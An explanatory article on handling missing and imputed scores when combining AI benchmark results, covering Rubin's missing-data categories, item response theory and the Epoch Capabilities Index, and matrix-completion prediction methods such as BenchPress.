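# Mixing Measured and Imputed Results in Combined AI Safety Evaluations

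## How one table comes to hold measured and imputed scores

In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a table of test results in which the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 32% on a set of hacking challenges. A footnote marks the figure as imputed. CAISI had results for only some of the challenges and estimated the rest with a statistical model.

Imputing means filling a gap in data with an estimated value. AI testing has many gaps because nobody runs every test on every model. Developers test their own models, governments and independent evaluators test them again, and academic groups rank models on public leaderboards. Some tests measure dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyber attacks. Others examine safeguards, meaning the training and filters that should stop a model from helping with an attack, or how a model behaves when it acts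 on its own. Anyone who wants to say which model is the most capable or the safest has to combine results from several sources and decide how to handle the missing ones.

### Tables, harnesses and judges

Combined evaluations usually put scores in a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. CTF-Archive-Diamond, the benchmark behind the 32%, has 285 hacking challenges, and a model's score is the share it solves.

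The score table summarizes a much wider grid called the response matrix, which has a column for every question and often just a 1 or a 0 in each cell. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, starts from this matrix. Averaging a model's results over one benchmark's questions gives its cell in the score table, but this can hide gaps. If a model attempted, say, 200 of the 285 challenges, the missing results are visible in the response matrix but not in the score table, where the model's percentage looks ordinary.

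Each score also depends on the harness, which is the software, prompts, tools and budget used to run the model on the test. CAISI allowed 1 million "weighted tokens", a measure of the text a model reads and writes, on the hacking challenges, and half that on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. CAISI says its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompt, agent software and budget. The prompt alone can affect scores, as in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers another Chinese model, where the mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt supplied by the developer.

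The harness, or agent software, makes it harder to define what a row represents. The Stanford chapter counts 128 entries on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and these pair 42 models with 31 harnesses. In safety testing, the safeguard settings can also differ. For the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI ran its capability tests on a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the system-level safeguards switched off, and its safeguard tests on a version with them on. Both choices make sense, but a reader who copies the two sets of results into one row labelled "GPT-5.5" is combining results from two different systems.

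The judge, which grades the answers, can be a person, a program that checks for an exact match, or another language model working from a marking scheme. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government testing bodies, recommends that evaluators always hold the grading constant across models. It allows them to fit the harness's prompts and settings to each model if they want to know what the model can do at its best, since a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about its ability. Two scores can therefore come from different harnesses even when both follow good practice.

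### Four ways to get a number into a cell

A measured score comes from running the model on the whole test and grading its answers. A self-reported score is a measured score published by the model's developer. Self-reported scores can be accurate. For example, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's figure on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, to check its own set-up. But the developer decides which tests to report. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old at the time. On CAISI's suite, which CAISI chose before seeing results, V4 Pro performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

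*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) divides imputed scores into two kinds according to *m*, the number of the test's questions that the model has already answered.

If *m* is above zero but short of the full test, the analyst extrapolates. The crudest method assumes the model would get the same share of the full test correct, which works if the attempted questions are a random sample but overestimates the score if they are easier than the rest. Item response theory (IRT), the method CAISI used for the 32%, adjusts for question difficulty. It estimates each question's difficulty from other models' results and this model's ability from the questions it attempted, then uses both to estimate its chance of answering each remaining question correctly.

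If *m* is zero, the model has never taken the test, and the analyst can use only its results on other tests and other models' results on this one. An imputed score deserves more trust when it is based on a partial run, because the run can reveal something those other results don't. For example, a model with an unusual weakness at hacking will probably fail some of the hacking tasks it attempts. Without a run, the prediction can reflect that weakness only if it also shows elsewhere in the table.

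A score alone doesn't show how it was produced, so *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a common format for storing evaluation results, has fields for who ran the test, on which model, with what settings, and how they computed the score. People who compile tables from public sources also have to choose between scores when sources differ. The table in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) uses the figure from the developer's release blog post if there is one, then the developer's longer technical documents, and a leaderboard only if none of those has a figure. That order favours self-reported scores. Most cells involve no such choice, though. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluation Cards* that only one party had reported any result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their collection.

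### Why cells stay empty

Most cells in a large public table have no score from anyone; in one compilation that Helm and colleagues cite, 77% were empty. The most common reason is probably money. Long agent tests use a lot of computing, and evaluators run fewer of them on expensive models. NAAIMES advises evaluators to weigh the number of questions and repeat runs against their budget, and leaves open whether using a cheaper, cut-down version of a test is good practice.

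A score can also be missing because a run failed, for example when a program crashed or a time limit expired. CAISI's May table has scores for only three of its four models on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, and CAISI mentions technical issues with its run of GPT-5.4 mini on that test.

Evaluators sometimes lack the access a benchmark requires. If the benchmark requires running the model on their own machines, they cannot test a closed model that is available only through its developer's servers.

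Tests also change over time, and some stop being reported separately. LiveCodeBench, a programming test, keeps adding problems, so older models were tested on 713 or 880 of them and newer models on all 1,055. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 has no column for Cybench or CVE-Bench, two earlier cyber tests, but its overall estimate of cyber ability still uses results from both.

A score may also be missing because somebody ran the test, disliked the result and did not publish it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), a paper on the documents that developers publish alongside their models, acknowledges that developers have an incentive to present their systems favourably and may disclose selectively. Z.ai reported no results for GLM-5.2 on cyber capability, agent security or safeguards. CAISI tested all three. In the safeguard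 tests, the model refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working exploit step by step. An outsider cannot tell from the missing results whether Z.ai had run tests of this kind and withheld the results or had never run them.

### Rubin's three kinds of missingness

These reasons matter statistically because they determine what an analyst can infer from a gap about the missing score. The standard account goes back to the statistician Donald Rubin, whose paper *Inference and Missing Data* (1976) worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that produced the gaps. Textbooks now derive three categories from that work, although Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, point out that the 1976 paper did not mention "missing completely at random", now the name for the simplest of them.

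*Y* is the complete table, with every score that would exist if everyone had run every evaluation, and *M* is the pattern of filled and empty cells. The categories differ in how P(*M* | *Y*), the probability of the pattern given the scores, depends on *Y*.

Scores are missing completely at random if P(*M* | *Y*) does not depend on the scores. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, a textbook section, gives the example of a weighing scale whose batteries run out. The equivalent in AI evaluation is a disk failure that wipes an arbitrary batch of test runs. The surviving scores are a representative sample of all the scores, so the analyst loses only precision.

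Scores are missing at random if P(*M* | *Y*) can vary with the scores in the table but not with the missing ones. Suppose a laboratory gives every model a cheap quiz on hacking and publishes all the results. It then picks models for an expensive hacking test by lottery, giving better odds to those that did well on the quiz. The models without a score on the expensive test will be weaker on average, but among models with the same quiz result, those with and without a test score do not differ systematically.

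The term "missing at random" is misleading, because values that fit the definition can be missing in an obvious pattern. *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?* (Bhaskaran and Smeeth, 2014) illustrates this with simulated medical records. Blood pressure is missing for 80% of young patients without heart disease and for 10% of elderly patients with it. The readings still count as missing at random because age and heart disease are recorded and explain the difference.

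Scores are missing not at random if the chance of a gap depends on the missing value even after the analyst has accounted for everything in the table. For example, a developer might test its model's resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past safeguards, and publish the score only if it is good. If two models match in every other column but one developer withheld its jailbreak score, that model is probably the less resistant of the two, and the analyst cannot tell this from the rest of the table.

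Which category a gap falls into depends on both its cause and what the table records. Deleting the column of quiz results from the laboratory's table would change the gaps in the expensive test from missing at random to missing not at random. The Stanford chapter overlooks this when it concludes that gaps due to a model's age, cost, availability or expected poor performance all violate the missing-at-random assumption. Some of these gaps need not violate it. For example, which LiveCodeBench problems a model has been tested on depends largely on its release date. Newer models do tend to be better, as the chapter observes, but release dates are public, so an analysis that accounts for them may be able to treat those gaps as missing at random. Gaps due to expected poor performance may or may not violate the assumption, depending on whether the tester's low expectations came from published scores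 or from a private trial run.

Rubin showed that an analyst using likelihood or Bayesian methods may ignore the process that caused the gaps if the scores are missing at random and the parameters of that process are distinct from those under study. As Bhaskaran and Smeeth explain, the data cannot show whether scores are missing at random, because a test would need the missing values. The assumption therefore has to rest on outside knowledge of how the gaps arose.

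### Two models and one gap

A single cell can greatly affect how models compare. In an invented example, two models take three safety tests, each scored from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. Model A scores 80, 70 and 30. Model B scores 75 and 65 on the first two tests and has no score on the third.

| Treatment of B's missing score | Model A | Model B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average whatever scores exist | 60 | 70 | B |
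| Fill the gap with zero | 60 | 46.7 | A |
| Fill the gap with A's score of 30 | 60 | 56.7 | A |
| Compare on the two shared tests only | 75 | 70 | A |

B scored lower than A on both tests that the two models took, but averaging the available scores still puts B ten points ahead, only because B was never run on the test where A did badly. Standard leaderboards also rank systems by mean accuracy, and *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) warns that the means may cover different agent software and different sets of tasks.

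The other treatments also have problems. *Missing data in benchmark scores*, from the documentation of beam, a program for ranking methods, describes a zero as an explicit decision to count failing to run as the worst outcome. That is reasonable for software that crashed, but for a safeguard test that nobody ran, it amounts to asserting that the model resisted nothing. Filling the gap with 30 is the same as using the column's average, since A's score is the only one there. The beam documentation discourages using averages because doing so fabricates values and pulls models towards the middle of the field. Comparing models only on shared tests invents no scores, but it discards A's 30, the most worrying number in the table.

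Once the missing third score is filled in, B averages higher than A only if that score is above 40. B trails A by five points on both shared tests, so a natural guess is about 25, though two tests are weak evidence. If B's developer had measured a 10 and withheld it, B's true average would be 50, not 70.

Imputed results also affect real rankings. In *TabArena* (2025), a leaderboard for machine-learning methods on tabular data, they act as unusually bad outliers for some methods, so the ranking changes when the averaging rule gives such outliers less weight.

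### Four views

CAISI fits one scale, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates each model's ability from the questions it has attempted. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* predicts each missing score from the existing ones, closely enough for a practitioner to decide whether the test is worth running. Others compare models only on tests they share. For example, *HAKARI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for search systems, ranks only models that have a result on every task in the selected range. A fourth view is that safety scores for hacking skill, safeguards and behaviour should be reported side by side rather than merged, because a good result on one may not make up for a bad result on another.

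## The case for one ability scale fitted to an incomplete table

An analyst can compare two AI models that took different tests if a third model took both. Suppose Model A scores 73% on an old hacking test and Model B scores 50% on a newer one, while Model C scores 88% on the old test and 27% on the new one. C's results show how much harder the new test is. After adjusting for this, the analyst would rate B well above A despite B's lower score.

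Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built an index on this idea. Its launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, claims that the index can compare any two models, even if they share no benchmark, and that it is "saturation-proof". A test saturates when the best models all score close to 100%. If a leaderboard replaces it with a harder test, later models get lower averages even though they have improved. A fitted scale accounts for the new test's difficulty, so the trend continues after the replacement.

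The argument works only if models good at one thing tend to be good at others, and mostly they are. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 benchmarks rank models and reports a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median is still 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories.

Simulations also favour a fitted scale over plain averaging. In *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026), averaging loses the true order of the systems when the table is sparse and the tests differ a lot in difficulty, while IRT recovers it. But the simulated scores were themselves generated by an IRT model, so the result shows only that IRT works when its assumptions hold.

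### From odds to a curve

IRT treats a question as an opponent. Give the model a strength *s* and the question a strength *t*, and let the odds of a correct answer be *s*/*t*. A model twice as strong as the question has odds of 2 to 1, or a probability of two thirds. If *p* is the probability of a correct answer, then

*p* / (1 − *p*) = *s* / *t*

Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference. With θ = ln *s* for the model's ability and δ = ln *t* for the question's difficulty,

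ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = θ − δ

and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)) = σ(θ − δ)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, 88% at two units, and 95% at three. Statisticians call this the one-parameter model, or the Rasch model.

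The curve gives exact numbers for the opening example if each test is treated as one large question. C's ability is two units above the old test's difficulty and one unit below the new test's, so the new test is three units harder. A is one unit above the old test and B is level with the new one, so B is two units ahead of A. If the curve is right, the scores can be compared because this gap would be the same on any third test, since δ cancels when one model's log-odds are subtracted from the other's.

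Real tests also differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones. A second parameter, the slope α, allows for this:

*p* = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

Linking a new test to the scale means estimating its slope as well as its difficulty. This takes at least two shared systems of different abilities, and in practice many more because scores are noisy. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined two links between an older test and its successor, one with seven shared systems and one with six. Each link had an 80% chance of detecting a stretch in the scale only if the stretch was around 25%. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% stretch would take 23 to 31 shared systems. Fitting a whole table helps by pooling many links, but a new test usually starts with few.

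### What the fit does with an empty cell

The fit chooses the abilities and difficulties that make the observed answers most probable. Each correct answer contributes a factor *p* to that probability, called the likelihood, and each wrong answer a factor 1 − *p*. With *y* = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one,

*L* = ∏ *p*^*y* (1 − *p*)^(1 − *y*), taken over the answered questions only.

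An empty cell doesn't change the likelihood. The missing answer would have been right with probability *p* or wrong with probability 1 − *p*. These sum to 1, so the cell only multiplies the likelihood by 1.

The fitted curve still implies a score for every cell. A's ability is two units below the new test's difficulty, so the curve predicts that A would score 12% on that test, which A never took. The 12% was not entered in the table and did not affect the fit, but anyone who accepts the scale also accepts that prediction.

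At the best estimate of a model's ability, the differences *y* − *p* over its answered questions add up to zero. Writing a value *v* into an empty cell, unlike leaving it empty, adds the term *v* − *p* to this sum. If *v* is a zero for a test that nobody ran, the term is negative and the estimated ability falls.

Suppose instead that the analyst fills each empty cell with the curve's own prediction and refits. Then *v* − *p* is zero and the ability estimate doesn't change. But its uncertainty shrinks, because the standard error of the ability is roughly 1/√Σ*p*(1 − *p*), and the sum now includes cells that contain no evidence. A model that had attempted 100 of 285 equally informative questions would get an interval about 40% narrower without answering any more questions. The ranking would stay the same, so a reader would have no way to notice that the interval was too narrow.

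Leaving the cell empty is safe only under Rubin's condition that the gaps are missing at random. If a developer withheld a bad result, the fit uses only the better results and overestimates the model's ability. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that developers may cherry-pick. It therefore runs some benchmarks itself and collects scores from independent leaderboards, and both sources report results whether they are good or bad. This reduces the bias on tests that outsiders can run, but not on tests that only the developer has.

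### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The index fits the curve with a slope to whole benchmark scores, not to single questions. It uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. In November 2026 Epoch switched the index to a Bayesian model. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates. A Bayesian fit returns a range of plausible values for each ability, difficulty and slope, while the older method returned one best value.

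Epoch AI's *Methodology* models the scatter of scores around the curve with a beta distribution, because scores lie between 0 and 1 and the distribution is confined to that range. For a predicted score μ, the standard deviation is 2σ_b√(μ(1 − μ)), where σ_b is the benchmark's own noise level. A benchmark with σ_b = 0.1 has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points around a predicted score of 50% and 6 points around a predicted 90%.

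The published figure for a model is the mean of its plausible abilities, with an interval that covers the middle 90% of them. The data cannot fix the scale's units, because predictions stay the same if we add the same number to every ability and difficulty, or if we stretch the scale and flatten the slopes to match. Epoch fixes the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two models therefore have no interval, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the record in November 2026 was 174, for Claude Fable 5.2.

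Epoch explains the slope using two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. The slope is 0.08 for WeirdML, a test of machine-learning tasks, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points from a score of 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

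A model at ECI 150 is 4.6 points above both tests. Multiplying by the slopes gives 0.37 and 0.97, which the logistic curve converts to 59% and 72%. The curve reaches 80% where α(*C* − *D*) = ln 4, or about 1.39, and 20% where α(*C* − *D*) = −ln 4, so the range in the last row is 2.77/α.

ARC-AGI, the steeper test, gives more information about a model whose ability is near the test's difficulty. If a different prompt shifts a score by five percentage points at ECI 150, the implied ability moves by about 2.6 points on WeirdML and 1.2 on ARC-AGI. At ECI 174, WeirdML is more informative because the curves predict about 91% on WeirdML and over 99% on ARC-AGI, where such a model can no longer be separated from a better one.

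This is why Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 0.1 and 0.9. Once a model qualifies, its extreme scores count too, but they add little information about its exact position on the scale. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a toy version of the index, in which a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, places a model at 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% places it at 176, give or take 4.

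Perfect scores are harder to fit because the curve never reaches 100%, so Epoch first lowers them to 99.9%. The choice of ceiling can change a model's estimated ability. On ARC-AGI, the curve reaches 99.9% about 33 points above the test's difficulty, but 99.99% about 44 points above it. Tim H (2026) raised this problem in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, within two weeks of the change. The problem affects the strongest models most, because they have the most scores of 100%.

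Epoch now also publishes indices for single fields, including one for cyber capability. According to Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry*, a page on the work of the researcher who leads the index, the best open-weight model on the cyber index in October 2026 was at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Claims like this matter for safety policy and require a common scale.

### What the Rosetta Stone paper tested

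The index grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Epoch and Google DeepMind. They fitted the sloped curve by least squares to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which left about 80% of the table's cells empty.

The most relevant test for empty cells is cross-validation, in which the analyst hides some of the scores, fits the statistical model to the rest and checks its predictions against the hidden ones. The mean squared error was 0.0098, or a typical miss of about ten percentage points. That is accurate enough to tell a strong AI model from a weak one, but not to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold set at a particular score.

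Ho and colleagues also tested the abilities against a measure outside the fit, METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long humans take to do tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, where ability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. GPQA Diamond alone explained 75%. The median estimate of the pace of progress also changed little when they dropped benchmarks at random. Across 100 such fits it was 0.54 units a year, against 0.55 with the full set, though individual fits ranged from roughly 0.43 to 0.64.

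They also checked for selective reporting by comparing abilities estimated from benchmarks that leading developers report with abilities estimated from benchmarks they don't. Estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, or about two and a half months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is only partly reassuring, because the comparison used 19 benchmarks and would not detect a developer hiding one bad result on a test that everyone else reports.

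The method's weakest result is in detecting sudden changes in the rate of progress. On simulated data, it usually detected a doubling of the rate within two or three months, but it also raised false alarms in 38% of simulations with no change. Ho and colleagues recommend using it as a prompt for further investigation, which seems right.

### Is one axis enough?

Ho and colleagues say that a single number cannot fully describe a model's abilities. Their prediction errors differed by model family. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

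Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, a method for finding the weighted sums of scores that account for most of the variation. The first component, which gives every benchmark a positive weight, accounted for about half of the variation. The second was borderline distinguishable from noise, but the five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, which were good at working as agents and weak at vision and mathematics. The method needs a full table, so Epoch first filled each gap using its five nearest neighbours in the data. The filled-in values repeat the patterns of the models they came from, so the analysis may overstate how strongly the real scores correlate.

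What a single ability scale leaves out can change which model ranks higher. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on Epoch AI's software engineering index. The software engineering index is probably more relevant to someone who worries about AI systems that write their own tools.

Supporters of one scale can reply that separate indices for separate fields solve this problem, and that fitting more axes requires more data. In August 2026 researchers refitted the index with four abilities for each test-taker, including groups of humans. The axes corresponded to abstract puzzles, science, agent work and older question-answering tests, and the four-axis version predicted held-out scores much better than a single axis did. But only 6% of the table's cells had scores, and repeated runs of the fit at first produced different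 sets of axes, which supports the point about data.

The runs agreed on the axes only after the researchers assumed that human experts do at least as well as generalists on every axis and that each release in a model family tends to improve on the one before. Even then, four runs out of ten placed the humans and some of the models differently. Nobody had run the main older question-answering tests on current frontier models, so those models' positions on the question-answering axis came from the assumptions. This is a problem for safety evaluators, who often run a test to find out whether a new release is better or worse than the last one.

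All of this concerns capability and leaves open whether safety has a single axis, though *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* applies the same family of models to eight safety benchmarks.

### How far apart is far apart?

Epoch's FAQ says the scale is linear, so in theory ten points mean the same improvement anywhere on it. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the equal steps come from the choice of curve, not from the data. On the logistic curve, going from 50% to 73% on a test is the same improvement as going from 88% to 95%. If the curve were a straight line, the second improvement would be less than a third of the first.

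The data don't show whether a logistic curve or a straight line is right. When Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, it fit about as well (R² of 0.868 against 0.864). Costa found the same ambiguity in a link between two versions of MMLU, a knowledge test. The estimated stretch between them, where 1 means no stretch, was 0.98 on the logistic scale but 1.31 on raw percentages.

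The choice of curve hardly matters for rankings. The essay reports that the index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' rank order, and calls the choice a fairly minor issue for the broad picture. It treats the benchmarks as a more serious concern. Designers aim new tests at current models, so a steady rise in the index could reflect steady progress, or uneven progress combined with a change in the kind of test people build. The fit can separate the two only by assuming that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape.

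It is fairly safe to conclude from the scale that B is ahead of A, at least when their intervals are well apart, but much less safe to conclude that progress has doubled. When the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, so the same history looks like a straight line on the index and exponential growth on the time horizon.

### Few models and many questions

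IRT comes from educational testing, where thousands of pupils may answer a few dozen questions. AI evaluation often has a few dozen models and thousands of questions, so each question's difficulty is estimated from very few answers. A question that all but one of 30 models got right could be slightly easy or extremely easy.

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, studied how much damage this does. They simulated tables of answers under three common IRT models, using question parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, so they knew the true values. They then tried to recover those values with four estimation tools: marginal maximum likelihood, the classical method; Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible solutions; variational inference, a faster approximation; and a neural network. Across 18,000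 simulated conditions, they checked rankings, predicted scores, question parameters and whether each tool could complete the estimation.

The classical tools could become unworkable on large benchmarks, and those that scaled could give unreliable rankings and question parameters when there were few models or their abilities did not follow a bell curve. Both conditions are common at the frontier, where an evaluator may have a dozen models from four or five developers. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), a study of coding agents, cites the work as finding that 30 test-takers are too few to estimate question parameters well.

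With enough models, estimates of question difficulty become stable. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) split 1,000 models into two random halves and used each half to estimate the difficulty of 14,042 questions. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.99. However, the 1,000 models represented only 50 combinations of model family and size.

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for small samples. It estimated difficulties from only 12 models, then repeated the fit with each model left out in turn. The correlation with the original estimates averaged at least 0.97 on every benchmark. But each repeated fit used 11 of the original 12 models, so the estimates should agree even if they are all wrong in the same way. The check shows that the estimates don't depend heavily on any single model, but not that they would hold for a different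 set of 12.

Epoch's index avoids much of this criticism because it treats a whole benchmark as one question. The Rosetta Stone table had 179 test-takers and 38 questions, a ratio closer to that of a school exam, and the current version doesn't assume that abilities follow a bell curve. But the results then depend on how tasks are grouped into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its weight without adding any data. Fits to individual tasks, such as those CAISI uses, avoid that problem but are more exposed to the one that Jiang and colleagues describe. Jiang and colleagues recommend that analysts simulate answers from their own fitted model, with the same number of test-takers and questions, and check whether the method recovers the values they put in. *Model or Scaffold?* adopts this safeguard.

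## The case for predicting a score instead of running the test

A fitted ability scale implies a score for every test that wasn't run on a model, but few people use it for that. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Yuchen Zeng and Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft Research argue that many test results are redundant, so an evaluator can run a few tests and predict the rest. Developers now report results on 40 or more benchmarks when they release a model, and they run the same tests many times beforehand to compare versions. These evaluations can cost thousands of dollars and take several days.

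Benchmarks are often redundant. For 127 of the 132 benchmarks they could compare, Zeng and Papailiopoulos found another whose scores correlate with it, positively or negatively, at 0.85 or more. Running both benchmarks in such a pair adds little. A safety evaluator with a small budget could also use predictions to decide which tests to run first, since testing a model with a predicted score of 60% on a hacking test is more urgent than testing one with a predicted 5%.

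The benchmarks are still necessary, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos don't claim otherwise. Unlike a predicted score, the results of a test run can show where a model fails and whether its training data included the questions.

### Completing a small table

Matrix completion fills gaps in a table by assuming the table has a simple structure. In this invented example, two models have taken four tests and a third has taken only two of them.

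| | Maths | Coding | Science | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Model B | 40 | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| Model C | 50 | 40 | ? | ? |

Suppose every model's row is a mix of the same two patterns. The rows for A and B can serve as the patterns, so C's row is *a* times A's row plus *b* times B's. C's two known scores determine the weights:

80*a* + 40*b* = 50

40*a* + 80*b* = 40

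The solution is *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.25. C's predicted science score is therefore 0.5 × 60 + 0.25 × 60 = 45, and its predicted hacking score is 0.5 × 20 + 0.25 × 80 = 30.

A table made from two patterns has rank 2, and two known scores are usually enough to fill in a whole row, however many tests there are. No two patterns fit real scores exactly, and different models are missing different scores. The usual method is therefore to find two numbers for each model and two for each test whose products, added together, come closest to the known scores.

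The predicted score of 30 depends on C following the same patterns as the other models, and would be far too high if C's developer had trained it to refuse hacking tasks.

### How BenchPress works

Zeng and Papailiopoulos built a prediction method called BenchPress. They first collected 4,493 public scores, which filled 7.6% of a table of 188 models and 316 benchmarks. They then merged near-duplicates and dropped models with fewer than 15 scores and benchmarks with fewer than eight. This left 2,604 scores, which filled 23.3% of a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks.

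BenchPress converts each percentage score *s* to log-odds, ln[*s*/(100 − *s*)], as IRT does, because scores bunch up near 0 and 100. It then rescales each benchmark to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. On this scale, its prediction for model *m* on benchmark *b* is

*x̂*(*m*, *b*) = *x̄*(*m*) + *u*₁(*m*)*v*₁(*b*) + *u*₂(*m*)*v*₂(*b*)

where *x̄*(*m*) is the model's average over its known scores, the two *u*s belong to the model and the two *v*s belong to the benchmark. (The published formula has further terms for the overall average and each benchmark's average, but the rescaling has already made these zero.) Reversing the two conversions turns the prediction back into a percentage.

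The fit chooses the *u*s and *v*s that minimize the squared error over the filled cells, plus a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of their squares, which discourages extreme values. Finding all of them at once is hard, but with the *v*s fixed, finding the *u*s is an ordinary regression problem, and vice versa. Alternating least squares therefore solves for each set in turn, holding the other fixed, and repeats. BenchPress does this from ten random starting points and averages the completed tables.

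The main reason for using two factors is that rank 2 gave the lowest error on hidden scores. It was still the best choice on the log-odds scale when Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed the newest 17 models as a block. They also report that two factors explain over 90% of the variation in the largest gap-free parts of the table. This is weaker evidence because those parts are small. One has 13 benchmarks but only six models, and six models can differ from their average in at most five independent ways.

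The first factor tracks general capability. The second separates long-context and coding tests from web-search and competition-maths tests.

### How large the errors are

The basic check of BenchPress hides about half of each model's known scores and predicts them from everything else. The median error was 4.63 points, while guessing each benchmark's average missed by about 10 points. An August 2026 update with 129 models and 253 benchmarks had a median error of 4.43 points, even though only 15.0% of its cells had scores. BenchPress also beat simple averages on tables that Zeng and Papailiopoulos rebuilt from two other public collections, with a median error of about 2.9 points on each.

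They also tried to imitate how people would use the method. In one experiment, they searched for the five benchmarks that best predict the rest and found GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1, which mostly test knowledge and reasoning. In another, they predicted the scores of 27 models, using only a few of each model's own results and data from models released before it.

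| Known scores for the target model | Median error in points |
|---|---|
| About half, at random | 4.63 |
| Five benchmarks chosen by search | 3.93 |
| Five chosen by search from a low-cost list | 4.55 |
| One at random, new model | 9.20 |
| Five at random, new model | 4.83 |
| Ten at random, new model | 2.57 |

Every row but the first counts the revealed scores as predictions with zero error, which makes the predictions look more accurate than they are. Grok 3 Beta, for example, has a median error of 0.5 points after ten revealed scores. But it has only 21 scores in the table, so ten of its errors are zero by definition and the median is roughly the smallest of the other eleven. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has 79 scores, the median error after ten revealed scores is 5.7. The 3.93 has a second problem, because the search chose the five benchmarks using the same table that was then used to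 score them.

The completed table preserves model rankings fairly well. It orders two models correctly 92.1% of the time when their true scores on a benchmark differ by at least five points, and 83.8% of the time with no minimum gap. The method is less good at identifying the top scorers, recovering 72.4% of the true top tenth on a typical benchmark. If the benchmark measures a dangerous capability, the top scorers are the models an evaluator most wants to find.

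A test on an earlier version of the same data is less encouraging. In *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network called MatrixFormer on more than a million artificial tables, then applied it to a table of scores for 83 models on 49 benchmarks. They removed a tenth of the models at a time, restored each one's available scores on up to 15 selected benchmarks and predicted its other scores.

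MatrixFormer's root-mean-square error was 0.91 standard deviations of a benchmark's scores. Kernel ridge regression, a more conventional method, had an error of 1.18, about the same as predicting each benchmark's average. The two papers don't contradict each other, because Saha and colleagues did not run BenchPress's method, and a root-mean-square error gives large misses far more weight than a median does. But half of all predictions miss by more than the median error, and a safety evaluator should care how large those misses get.

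### From a prediction to an interval

BenchPress also uses a small neural network to estimate how large the error in each prediction is likely to be. The network learns from the hidden scores and outputs a risk score *r*. Its inputs are how much 15 versions of the prediction differ, including 12 from other methods, and how well the table supports the prediction, for example how many scores the model and the benchmark have and whether either has a closely related one in the table.

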